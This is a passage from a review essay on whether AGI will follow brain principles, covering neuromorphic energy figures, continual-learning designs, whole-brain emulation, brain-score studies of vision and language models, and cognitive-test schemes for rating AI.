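Most of these energy figures are calculations. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (2026), for instance, relies on the 45-nanometre estimate and includes no measurements from Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2, two chips built for spiking networks. Counting additions also ignores the energy a computer uses to move data.

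Results from hardware have been more modest. *Closing the Theory-Practice Gap* estimates that spiking transformers are 38 to 57 times as efficient as a standard vision transformer. In preliminary results from 2025, a small language model that Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted to Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as a transformer on a low-power graphics processor. The gap is large, although the tasks differ and the figures aren't strictly comparable.

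IBM's chips suggest that spikes may not be the most useful feature of the brain to copy. In 2014, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM built TrueNorth, whose million artificial neurons communicated by spikes. NorthPole, which the team described in 2023, kept the brain's close mixing of memory and processing but did not use spikes. Running a standard image-recognition network, it was 25 times as energy-efficient as a graphics processor built with comparable manufacturing technology.

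Some researchers save energy by copying the method of one brain region instead. 刘 (2026), in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, describes a planning program by Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology and colleagues, based on research into the hippocampus. It keeps a map of how situations relate to one another, randomly generates possible futures and builds plans out of reusable parts. The team tested it on finding routes, locating itself in abstract spaces, and assembling and dismantling block structures. It can adapt to changes without retraining and needs far less energy than a language model. However, its designers intend it for robots and cars and don't expect it to replace language models.

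### Nested Learning

Advocates of brain-like AI most often cite continual learning as the ability current systems lack, and Google has a brain-inspired proposal for it. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the last few minutes but can't form lasting new memories. The model's weights hold what it learned in training and its attention layers hold the text it is processing, but it has no form of memory between the two.

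Like Sapient, Behrouz and colleagues took the idea of several speeds from the brain's rhythms. HRM applies it to working on one puzzle, while Nested Learning applies it to learning. Their model, Hope, contains a chain of memory blocks that adjust their own weights at different intervals. To take invented numbers, one block might change after every 16 words, the next after every 256 and the next after every 4,096. A passing detail would mainly change the fast block, which would soon overwrite it, while a recurring pattern would also change the slow ones.

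At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged about 57 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52 percent for a transformer of the same size. It beat Titans, an earlier Google design that also adjusts its memory while running, by less than a percentage point. These tests mainly measure the knowledge a model gains from an ordinary training run, so they provide little evidence about whether Hope could keep improving over months in a job. Sutton and Javed arrived at a similar idea by trying to fix backpropagation, so if the approach works on a large scale, it will be hard to tell how much of its success comes from imitating the brain.

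### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins's theory that the neocortex repeats a single circuit has been tested more directly. In 2024 Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project, now a separate non-profit organisation, to build software on that principle. Its program, Monty, consists of learning modules that each represent one column of cortex. Each module receives the readings and position of a small moving sensor, and records where each feature lies on an object. To recognise a mug, the module moves the sensor about and rules out objects that lack the detected feature at that place. Modules examining different parts of the mug can also vote on what it is, so they need fewer movements to recognise it.

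In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 household objects. It learned new objects without forgetting earlier ones, and learning took far less computation than training a vision transformer. These are advantages for a robot, but they are easier to achieve when a program keeps a separate model of each object, as Monty does, than when it stores everything in one set of weights. The experiment also didn't test Hawkins's claim that the same circuit handles language and mathematics.

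### Whole-brain emulation

The most literal way to build AGI on the principles of the human brain is to copy a whole brain into a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to see its connections, reconstruct the network of cells from the images, and simulate it. They would need to know how neurons behave but wouldn't need a theory of intelligence.

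Researchers have completed simplified versions of all these steps for the fruit fly. They cut a fly's brain into about 7,000 slices, each roughly 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software followed each cell from slice to slice, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the finished map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

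Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation the same year, using the same simple leaky-voltage model for every neuron. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. The simulation left out hormones, spontaneous activity and learning.

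Nobody has a complete map of the mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the brain, with more than 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. Before the scan, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare the neurons' wiring with their activity. Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The team wired the simulation using data from many mice, so it represents a typical cortex and contains no particular animal's memories.

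A human brain is vastly larger than a fly's. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. The whole brain is about 1.2 million times that volume, so scanning it at the same resolution would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes. Correcting the reconstructions of its 86 billion neurons at the fly project's rate would take about 20 million person-years. Better software is already reducing that work, but would have to reduce it enormously to make mapping a human brain practical.

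Knowing the wiring is also not enough. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals often differed from what biologists would predict from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't wired to. Such experiments are possible on a worm, and the MICrONS team could record neural activity in its mouse before scanning the brain, but no existing method can record every neuron in a living human brain. Even with a perfect scan, researchers would have to guess at much of what the connections do.

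## Do AI systems grow more brain-like as they grow more capable?

If networks trained only to label photographs or predict text become more like brains as they improve, resemblance might show how far AI has come, as in the indicator claim. Neuroscientists have tested this for over a decade by comparing activity inside networks with brain recordings from animals and people. They have mostly found that resemblance rises early in training and then levels off, while the networks' abilities keep growing.

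### How to calculate a brain score

Researchers show a person or an animal stimuli, such as photographs or sentences, and record how the brain responds. In monkeys they often use electrodes, which record the activity of single neurons or small groups of them. In people they mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and tracks the timing of responses more precisely. They then feed the same stimuli to an artificial network and save the activity of one of its layers.

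A layer may have thousands of units, and none of them corresponds to any particular neuron. The researchers therefore fit a regression, which predicts the response of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of the units' activity. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W and constants b that minimise

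‖y − (Wx + b)‖² + α‖W‖²

Here x is the network's activity, y is the recorded response, and α sets the penalty on large weights, which helps stop the regression from fitting noise. The researchers fit W and b on most of the stimuli and use them to predict the responses to the rest. The correlation, r, between the predicted and recorded responses is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

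Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, which they call the noise ceiling, and divide by it:

brain score = r(predicted, recorded) / noise ceiling

Suppose a voxel's responses to four new pictures are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the regression predicts 3, 6, 4 and 7. The correlation is 10/√(20 × 10), or about 0.71. Dividing by a noise ceiling of 0.8 gives a brain score of about 0.88. Some researchers instead report the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation and therefore lower for the same fit.

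Researchers can estimate the ceiling by showing a person the same stimulus again, or by checking how well other people's brain responses predict that person's. Any error in the estimate carries over to the score. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) is about this problem.

The main alternative, representational similarity analysis (RSA), needs no regression. The researcher measures how much the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli differ in the brain, does the same in the network, and checks whether the two lists of differences agree. Suppose the brain's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 0.2, to a dog and a car by 0.8, and to a cat and a car by 0.9, while in the network the same differences are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. The cat and the dog are the most similar pair in both, but the order of the other two pairs is reversed, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5.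 Because RSA compares only the differences between stimuli, the brain and the network can have different numbers of units. But it normally gives every unit equal weight, so it can miss a resemblance that involves only some of them.

### Vision

The idea that better AI is more brain-like got its first strong support from object recognition. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) showed macaques 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They compared thousands of convolutional networks and found that those that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT responses better. The best network explained about half of the explainable variance in those responses, although it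 was trained only to recognise objects.

Later networks broke this pattern. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, looked at 104 networks on Brain-Score, a website that ranks models by their brain scores. As networks became more accurate at labelling ImageNet photographs, they became worse at predicting activity in IT. The researchers found the same trend in 135 networks tested on recordings from two more monkeys.

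Those recordings also showed that IT neurons responded strongly to the parts of each picture that contained faces, other objects or cues that tend to accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues then retrained six networks, adding a penalty for relying on parts of a picture other than those people had marked as important in an online game. The retrained networks predicted IT better than any of the others, so the decline seems to come from the features that networks learn in ordinary training rather than from accuracy itself. The evidence is fairly narrow, because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the 95 neurons were in areas chosen because they respond to faces.

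Published networks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one scores higher than another. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the design, the size and the number of images. They tested each one against recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system. They also checked whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do. These curves fitted the results:

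brain score = 0.48 − 0.55C^−0.16

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4C^−0.06

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. According to these curves, increasing training from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations raises the brain score from 0.35 to 0.45 and the behavioural score from 0.19 to 0.54. If the trends continued that far, another ten-thousandfold increase would add only about 0.02 to the brain score but about 0.20 to the behavioural score. So networks' mistakes can keep becoming more like those of primates after their internal activity has almost stopped becoming more like the brain's.

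A limit of 0.48 looks inconsistent with the figure of about 90 percent that Feather and colleagues give for macaque visual cortex. The difference is probably due partly to what they count as 100 percent, which is how well one animal's brain predicts another's. That is lower than how well a neuron's responses match its own on a second showing. The two studies also use different recordings. A brain score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as 100 percent.

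*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but its results are compatible with brain similarity levelling off as models grow and train for longer. The researchers trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, and compared them with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four. Similarity to the brain rose with the size of the model, the amount of training and the use of photographs of the sort people see. But the effect of size was small. The average correlation rose from 0.096 for a model with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion, so a model about 52 times as large scored only 11 percent higher. The largest model reached half of its final score about 2 percent of the way through training.

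Raugel and colleagues found that the model came to match early visual areas quickly, but matched areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only after far more training. Larger models also had the clearest advantage in matching those prefrontal areas. The areas that the model matched last tend to be those that grow most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). So resemblance to the front of the brain might remain informative for longer than resemblance to the visual cortex, though the study covers only one family of models, and its participants only looked at pictures.

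By November 2026 the evidence for a plateau was much broader. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared over 600 vision models with eight sets of brain recordings, taken with electrodes in macaques and with fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrodes on the scalp) in people. Similarity scores levelled off in all eight sets as pretraining grew. Adding training images helped more than adding weights.

The study also shows that copying the brain's design gives a head start that more training can erase. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, was modelled on the visual cortex. It scored well after very little training, when vision transformers were far behind, but with enough images the transformers caught up and some overtook it. This suggests that a network doesn't need a brain-like design to reach a high brain score.

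Adding brain recordings raised scores more than changing the models did. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose by about the same amount each time they doubled the number of recordings used to fit the regression. A laboratory can therefore raise a network's brain score by collecting more recordings from its monkeys, without changing the network. This makes the score an awkward measure of AI progress, and only scores from the same recordings and the same procedure are worth comparing.

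### Language

Research on language models also began with enthusiasm that later work qualified. In *The neural architecture of language*, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. On two of the sets, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better, whereas performance on a range of other language tests showed no such relationship. It seemed that training models to predict text was making them more like the brain's language system.

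In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed this relationship through the training of eight models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared 34 copies of each model, which the developers had saved at different points in training, with five sets of recordings from the language network. These brain areas, mostly on the left side, respond to language but very little to arithmetic or music.

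For about the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words), brain scores stayed close to those of an untrained model. They then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed roughly flat up to 300 billion. The models were thus about as brain-like as they would get within the first 3 percent of their training. Models of very different sizes followed nearly the same path. Larger models did not reliably score higher when the comparison used the same number of units from each model.

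Brain scores rose as the models learned grammar, such as how to make verbs agree with their subjects. The models' world knowledge and common-sense reasoning developed later and kept improving after brain scores had stopped rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is because the brain's language network mainly handles the structure of language, while most reasoning happens in other parts of the brain. People whose language areas are badly damaged can often still do mathematics and solve problems.

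Reading times suggest that language models eventually become less like people as they train. When 180 people read a set of stories word by word, they slowed down at difficult words. Early in training, the models had trouble predicting the same words. But language models become better than people at predicting the next word, so they learn to predict words that still slow people down. After about 2 billion tokens of training, models with higher brain scores no longer matched reading times better, and in the larger models the relationship turned negative.

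The flat brain score here is therefore partly a result of the researchers' choice to measure the language network. There is no reason to expect a model that learns to solve physics problems to become more like a part of the brain that doesn't solve them. Similarity to the language network also can't be used to detect progress towards general intelligence beyond a fairly modest level, because a model trained on a few billion tokens already matches the network about as well as a much more capable model does.

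### Reasoning models

People rely heavily on another set of areas, the multiple-demand network, when they do mathematics or face an unfamiliar problem. If current AI is coming to think more like people, its processing might increasingly resemble activity in this network. Some researchers have started by comparing behaviour. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses the length of a model's written reasoning to measure its effort, and reports that this lines up with human effort on tasks that involve finding the best explanation for some facts. This may only mean that harder problems take more steps for both people and models.

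*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 32 people learning simple video games without being told the rules. Players moved a coloured square around a grid and had to discover which squares were keys, doors or enemies. The researchers gave the same games, as text, to eight open reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. They compared these models with programs that learn each game from scratch by reinforcement learning.

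The reasoning models discovered how to win in about as many steps as people, while the reinforcement learners needed orders of magnitude more. The reasoning models' internal activity also predicted brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement learners' did, and more than six times better than that of untrained copies of the same models. Training improved these predictions much more than it usually does in studies of the language network, and the task required people to learn and plan.

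But among the reasoning models, DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to people in how it discovered the rules and progressed through the levels, while a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, best predicted brain activity. Qwen is much smaller and uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time. People won 75 percent of the levels they tried and the models won between 11 and 65 percent, so predicting human brain activity fairly well did not make the models as good at playing as people.

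The match may also have little to do with reasoning. Botos and colleagues varied what the models received and found that the match depended on how a model represented the current state of the game, not on the planning that followed. They made the brain comparison with the models' written reasoning switched off. Many systems far short of AGI could represent where the keys and enemies are.

The evidence from creative thinking is mixed. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used RSA to compare models with between 270 million and 72 billion weights to brain recordings of 170 people thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Larger models were more similar to the default mode network, which is active when people imagine or remember things, but not to the frontoparietal network, which helps control attention.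 In both networks, similarity was higher when people's ideas were more original. These relationships were clearest early in the creative process.

Similarity to the brain may depend on matching the model to the brain area, as well as on general ability. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialised for one kind of cognition fit the corresponding part of the brain better. Whether ordinary language models develop such specialised parts on their own is a separate question. Nobody has yet compared models with the multiple-demand network throughout training as thoroughly as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with the language network, so it is not known whether similarity there would also level off.

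### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, offers an explanation of why networks would resemble brains without being trained to. It argues that photographs and sentences come from the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should arrive at similar descriptions of it. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall and have to infer what casts them.

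Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further. If brains are subject to similar pressures, more capable AI should also converge with the brain.

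Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis only on artificial networks, using about a thousand pictures with captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, which saw the pictures, and a language model, which read the captions. They then counted how many neighbours the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with strong vision models, even though the language models had never seen an image. The highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. That is well above the 0.1 or so expected by chance, but they acknowledged that it was unclear whether 0.16 indicated strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

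The brain studies support part of the hypothesis. Gokce and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs, training methods and amounts of data reach similar brain scores at large scale. But the scores level off well below the noise ceiling, when they should keep rising towards it if the networks were also approaching the brain's representation. Large networks may have more in common with one another than with brains, since they share the internet as a source of data and don't have to keep a body alive.

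Raugel and colleagues' experiment with different images also suggests that convergence depends on training data. They trained three copies of one model on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more like the human brain during training, so some visual features are worth learning from almost any kind of image. But the model trained on ordinary photographs ended up closest to the brain, even in the earliest visual area. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits, an even narrower set of images, hardly changed a network's brain score.

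AI might also converge with people simply because researchers often try to imitate human abilities and choose their tests and designs accordingly, as Huh and colleagues pointed out. Language models may resemble people only because they learned from human writing. If so, the resemblance would be a poor guide to the kind of system Sutton proposes, which would learn mainly from its own experience.

### Objections to brain scores

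Critics of brain scores argue that a high score may have little to do with what makes a network intelligent. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three sets of recordings from Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 study. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so the brain's response to one sentence resembles its response to the next. If researchers choose their test sentences at random, many will come right before or after training sentences from the same passage. With test sentences chosen this way, a simple feature that recorded only how close sentences were in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

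When the researchers held out whole blocks of sentences, the timing feature stopped helping, but sentence length and position in the passage still accounted for the scores of untrained models. On the most widely used fMRI dataset, those two features and a fixed code for each word accounted for most of what a trained model could predict. The model's more sophisticated representation of context added only a little.

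AlKhamissi and colleagues designed their study partly to address this criticism. They held out entire topics or stories, which halved the trained models' raw scores on one set of recordings. They also checked whether each measure distinguished real sentences from random strings of tokens. The regression method passed this test, and RSA did less well. Centered kernel alignment, another popular similarity measure, failed and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Under the stricter procedure, untrained models still scored about half as well as trained ones.

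Researchers disagree about how damaging this last result is. An untrained transformer has random weights but still mixes information from neighbouring words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that this mixing accounts for much of its score. Arguably, the design has a real but shallow resemblance to the language network even before training. But the result clearly weakens the claim that resemblance to the brain shows how near AGI is, since a system that can't do anything useful gets half marks.

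Model size causes a similar problem. A larger model usually has more units in each layer, which gives the regression more predictors. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), when one group of researchers compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same number of units, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. The review also describes work in which particular linguistic properties contributed to the match, so trained models' scores aren't just an artefact.

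In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised the deeper objection that good prediction doesn't show that a network and a brain work in the same way. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always go together. A network that recognises cats by their fur could therefore predict the activity of a brain area that recognises them by their outline, because both respond to the same pictures. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to separate shape from texture, perhaps by showing a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually call this a cat, while many networks trained on ImageNet call it an elephant. Bowers and colleagues wanted researchers to rely more on experiments like this, which vary one thing at a time, and less on scores over large collections of pictures.

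In a published reply, James DiCarlo and colleagues defended both the use of models that can take in any image and a common scheme for evaluating them. On their view, revealing experiments should be added to the shared tests, so that every model has to account for the results. As a point about method, this seems a reasonable answer to the objection, but it is also a concession that high scores on the older tests are not enough.

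Using a model to control brain activity is a harder test than using it to predict that activity. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, from the Kempner Institute at Harvard, describes such a test. Leading vision models had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. The researchers used each model to generate images that should make neurons fire at chosen levels, then recorded the neurons' responses as monkeys viewed the images. This revealed differences between the models. A model that predicts well by relying on a coincidence in ordinary photographs is likely to fail this test, because the images it generates may not share that coincidence.

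Even people impressed by brain scores rarely conclude that AI and brains work the same way. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) treats the match with the brain's language network as evidence of some correspondence, but notes that language models also learn things that aren't part of human language, such as when a new line of text will begin. If the claim in the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) is correct, then a better model of biology probably needn't be a better AI either.

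### Centaur

Another way to make AI resemble people is to train it on their behaviour, as Marcel Binz and colleagues did in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, in a data set called Psych-101, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary English. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each participant's choices, and called the result Centaur.

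Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the original Llama did and, in nearly every experiment, better than the models psychologists had designed for that experiment. On average, it assigned about 14 percent more probability than the psychologists' models to what people chose. It still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, including a new cover story and a new set of options. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, although Binz and colleagues had not trained it on brain recordings.

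Critics soon found cases where Centaur behaved nothing like a person. Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people typically recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding changed the instructions to tell the participant always to press a particular key. A person would have done so, but Centaur often went on predicting the choices that people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it had learned statistical patterns in people's answers without needing to understand the task.

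These failures matter most if Centaur is supposed to be a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues also proposed a more modest use for it, as a tool for finding theories. In one example, they looked for choices that Centaur could predict but a simpler, existing psychological model couldn't, and used them to improve that model. This works even if Centaur makes its predictions in an inhuman way, as long as they are right for the experiment being studied.

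Centaur also helps to distinguish resemblance from ability. It imitates people much better than Llama does and has a somewhat higher brain score, but few people would say that the extra training brought it closer to AGI. It learned to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their good choices. A developer could make an AI system look much more human on such a measure in a few days without making it more capable.

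### Foundation models of the brain

The latest dispute concerns models that learn directly from brain recordings. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the approach behind language models will also work for the brain, with predictions improving as the data grow. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such models in 2026. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), for example, presents a model that predicts how people's brains respond to complex stimuli. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

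There are good reasons to expect the predictions to improve. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that neurons act together in patterns, which researchers can recover from quite different samples of the cells. These patterns are much the same across individuals and often similar across related tasks, so a model can pool recordings from many brains. Gokce and colleagues also found support for this when they trained a small vision transformer alternately on photographs and brain recordings. Its brain scores generally kept rising as they added recordings, with no clear sign of levelling off. Only one dataset, a particularly noisy EEG set, slightly lowered the scores. Recordings from later visual areas raised the scores more than those from early ones.

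Linsley and colleagues worry that even with better prediction, neuroscientists might only exchange one system they don't understand for another. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), the cognitive scientist Mariya Toneva suggests studying networks much as biologists study fruit flies, by altering them in ways researchers could never alter a person and learning from what changes. She would first make language models more brain-like by training them on brain recordings made during natural tasks. A network doesn't have to be a faithful copy of the brain for this purpose, but researchers do need to check any finding in real brains.

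According to The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, feedback, the mechanics of the body and a modular organisation all shape what animal brains do. When a squirrel jumps, its movement changes what it sees next, and its tendons help it land. Recordings of a person lying still in a scanner contain almost no information about this kind of interaction between body and brain. A model could therefore predict those recordings very well and still miss much of what the brain is for.

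This work doesn't directly show whether AI becomes more brain-like as it becomes more capable, because the models' developers deliberately built in the resemblance. If TRIBE v2 predicts the brain better than DINOv3 does, that reflects its training data, not a tendency of intelligent systems to converge. Evidence that training on brain recordings also made systems better at reasoning or learning would be more relevant, because it would support the claim that AGI will be built on the brain's principles. Stanford's project may eventually provide enough data to try this on a large scale. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project's scientists plan to collect recordings over five years, and that there are doubts about whether the resulting model will be feasible or useful.

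## What do tests built on human cognition say about current AI?

Brain scores level off while AI systems keep gaining abilities, so several research groups compare abilities directly, using tests based on research into human cognition. Three such schemes give very different impressions of current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 an "AGI score" of 57 percent in 2025. Google DeepMind has designed a way to rank a system against a sample of people, but its paper profiles only imaginary systems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, the best score rose from 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent in about six months.

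### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, g, was responsible. Psychologists have since used factor analysis to infer such hidden abilities from the correlations between tests. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with the hidden ability. If that ability is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

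r = λ₁λ₂

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 on g and a reading test has a loading of 0.7. If the tests shared only g, their correlation would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If it is 0.75, they share something besides g, and the psychologist adds a narrower factor, such as verbal ability, to account for the rest.

John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results in this way for a 1993 book. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines his results with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, by the 2000s almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

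Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between people, so it misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree. If all adults were equally good at finding their way back to a room they had just left, scores on a test of this ability would not correlate with scores on any other test, and the theory would leave the ability out. Researchers who apply the theory to AI could then overlook something an AGI might need.

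### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from CHC theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in everything scores 100 percent. They chose equal weights to reward breadth. These are their results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
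| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability covers several narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, with 2 points for each. The scheme specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system on them by hand. It leaves out movement, touch and the specialised know-how that employers value.

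Memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story, learning a named procedure and carrying it out later, and applying a user's earlier corrections without a reminder. Both models scored zero, so none of the 30-point rise between them came from memory storage. Most of the rise came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

A system could score zero on memory storage and still reach 90 percent by scoring the full 10 points on each of the other nine abilities. It would start each day without anything it had learned the day before. A system with 9 points in every ability would also score 90 percent, and it might be slightly worse than an educated adult at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues would not call either system an AGI, since they require 100 percent, but the total doesn't show which one is closer to doing a person's job.

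Other ways of combining the scores also have problems. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the forgetful system zero, but it would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero and hide the progress between them. Giving memory storage 30 points and dividing the remaining 70 equally among the other nine would put GPT-5 at 44 percent instead of 57. The choice of weights can therefore change the apparent distance to AGI by more than ten points, even when the test results stay the same.

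Researchers call a profile jagged if it is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. The AGI score shows the gaps in such a profile better than the peaks, because it is capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had the maximum 10 points for mathematics, so later systems cannot score higher there, even though Claude has since helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The project's website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 percent score is for a system that several generations of models have overtaken.

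### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests, including the AGI score and Chollet's puzzles, don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They propose a profile across ten faculties instead of a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

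In their procedure, researchers first give the system many tasks, each aimed at one faculty. The tasks stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Researchers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. If a system were in the 80th percentile for reasoning and the 5th for learning, the separate scores would show a gap that an average would hide.

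Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks, and one that is above the median on all ten to do well on many. Most people would fail to meet the second standard, even if human abilities are fairly strongly correlated. If the faculties were unrelated in people, the chance of being above the median on all ten would be (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1 in 11.

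Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition don't matter for machines, and that machines have useful processes that people lack. Because their profile of a system doesn't depend on how the system works, it is a weak test of whether AGI must be brain-like. A system that did well on the memory tasks by searching a file of notes would get the same percentile as one that did equally well using something like a hippocampus.

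Most of the tests the scheme requires don't exist yet. In March 2026 Google opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities where it saw the largest gaps. Burnell and Kelly's announcement offered $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by April 16 and results on June 1. A winning entry would supply one of the many tests a full profile needs, and researchers would still have to give it to a representative sample of people.

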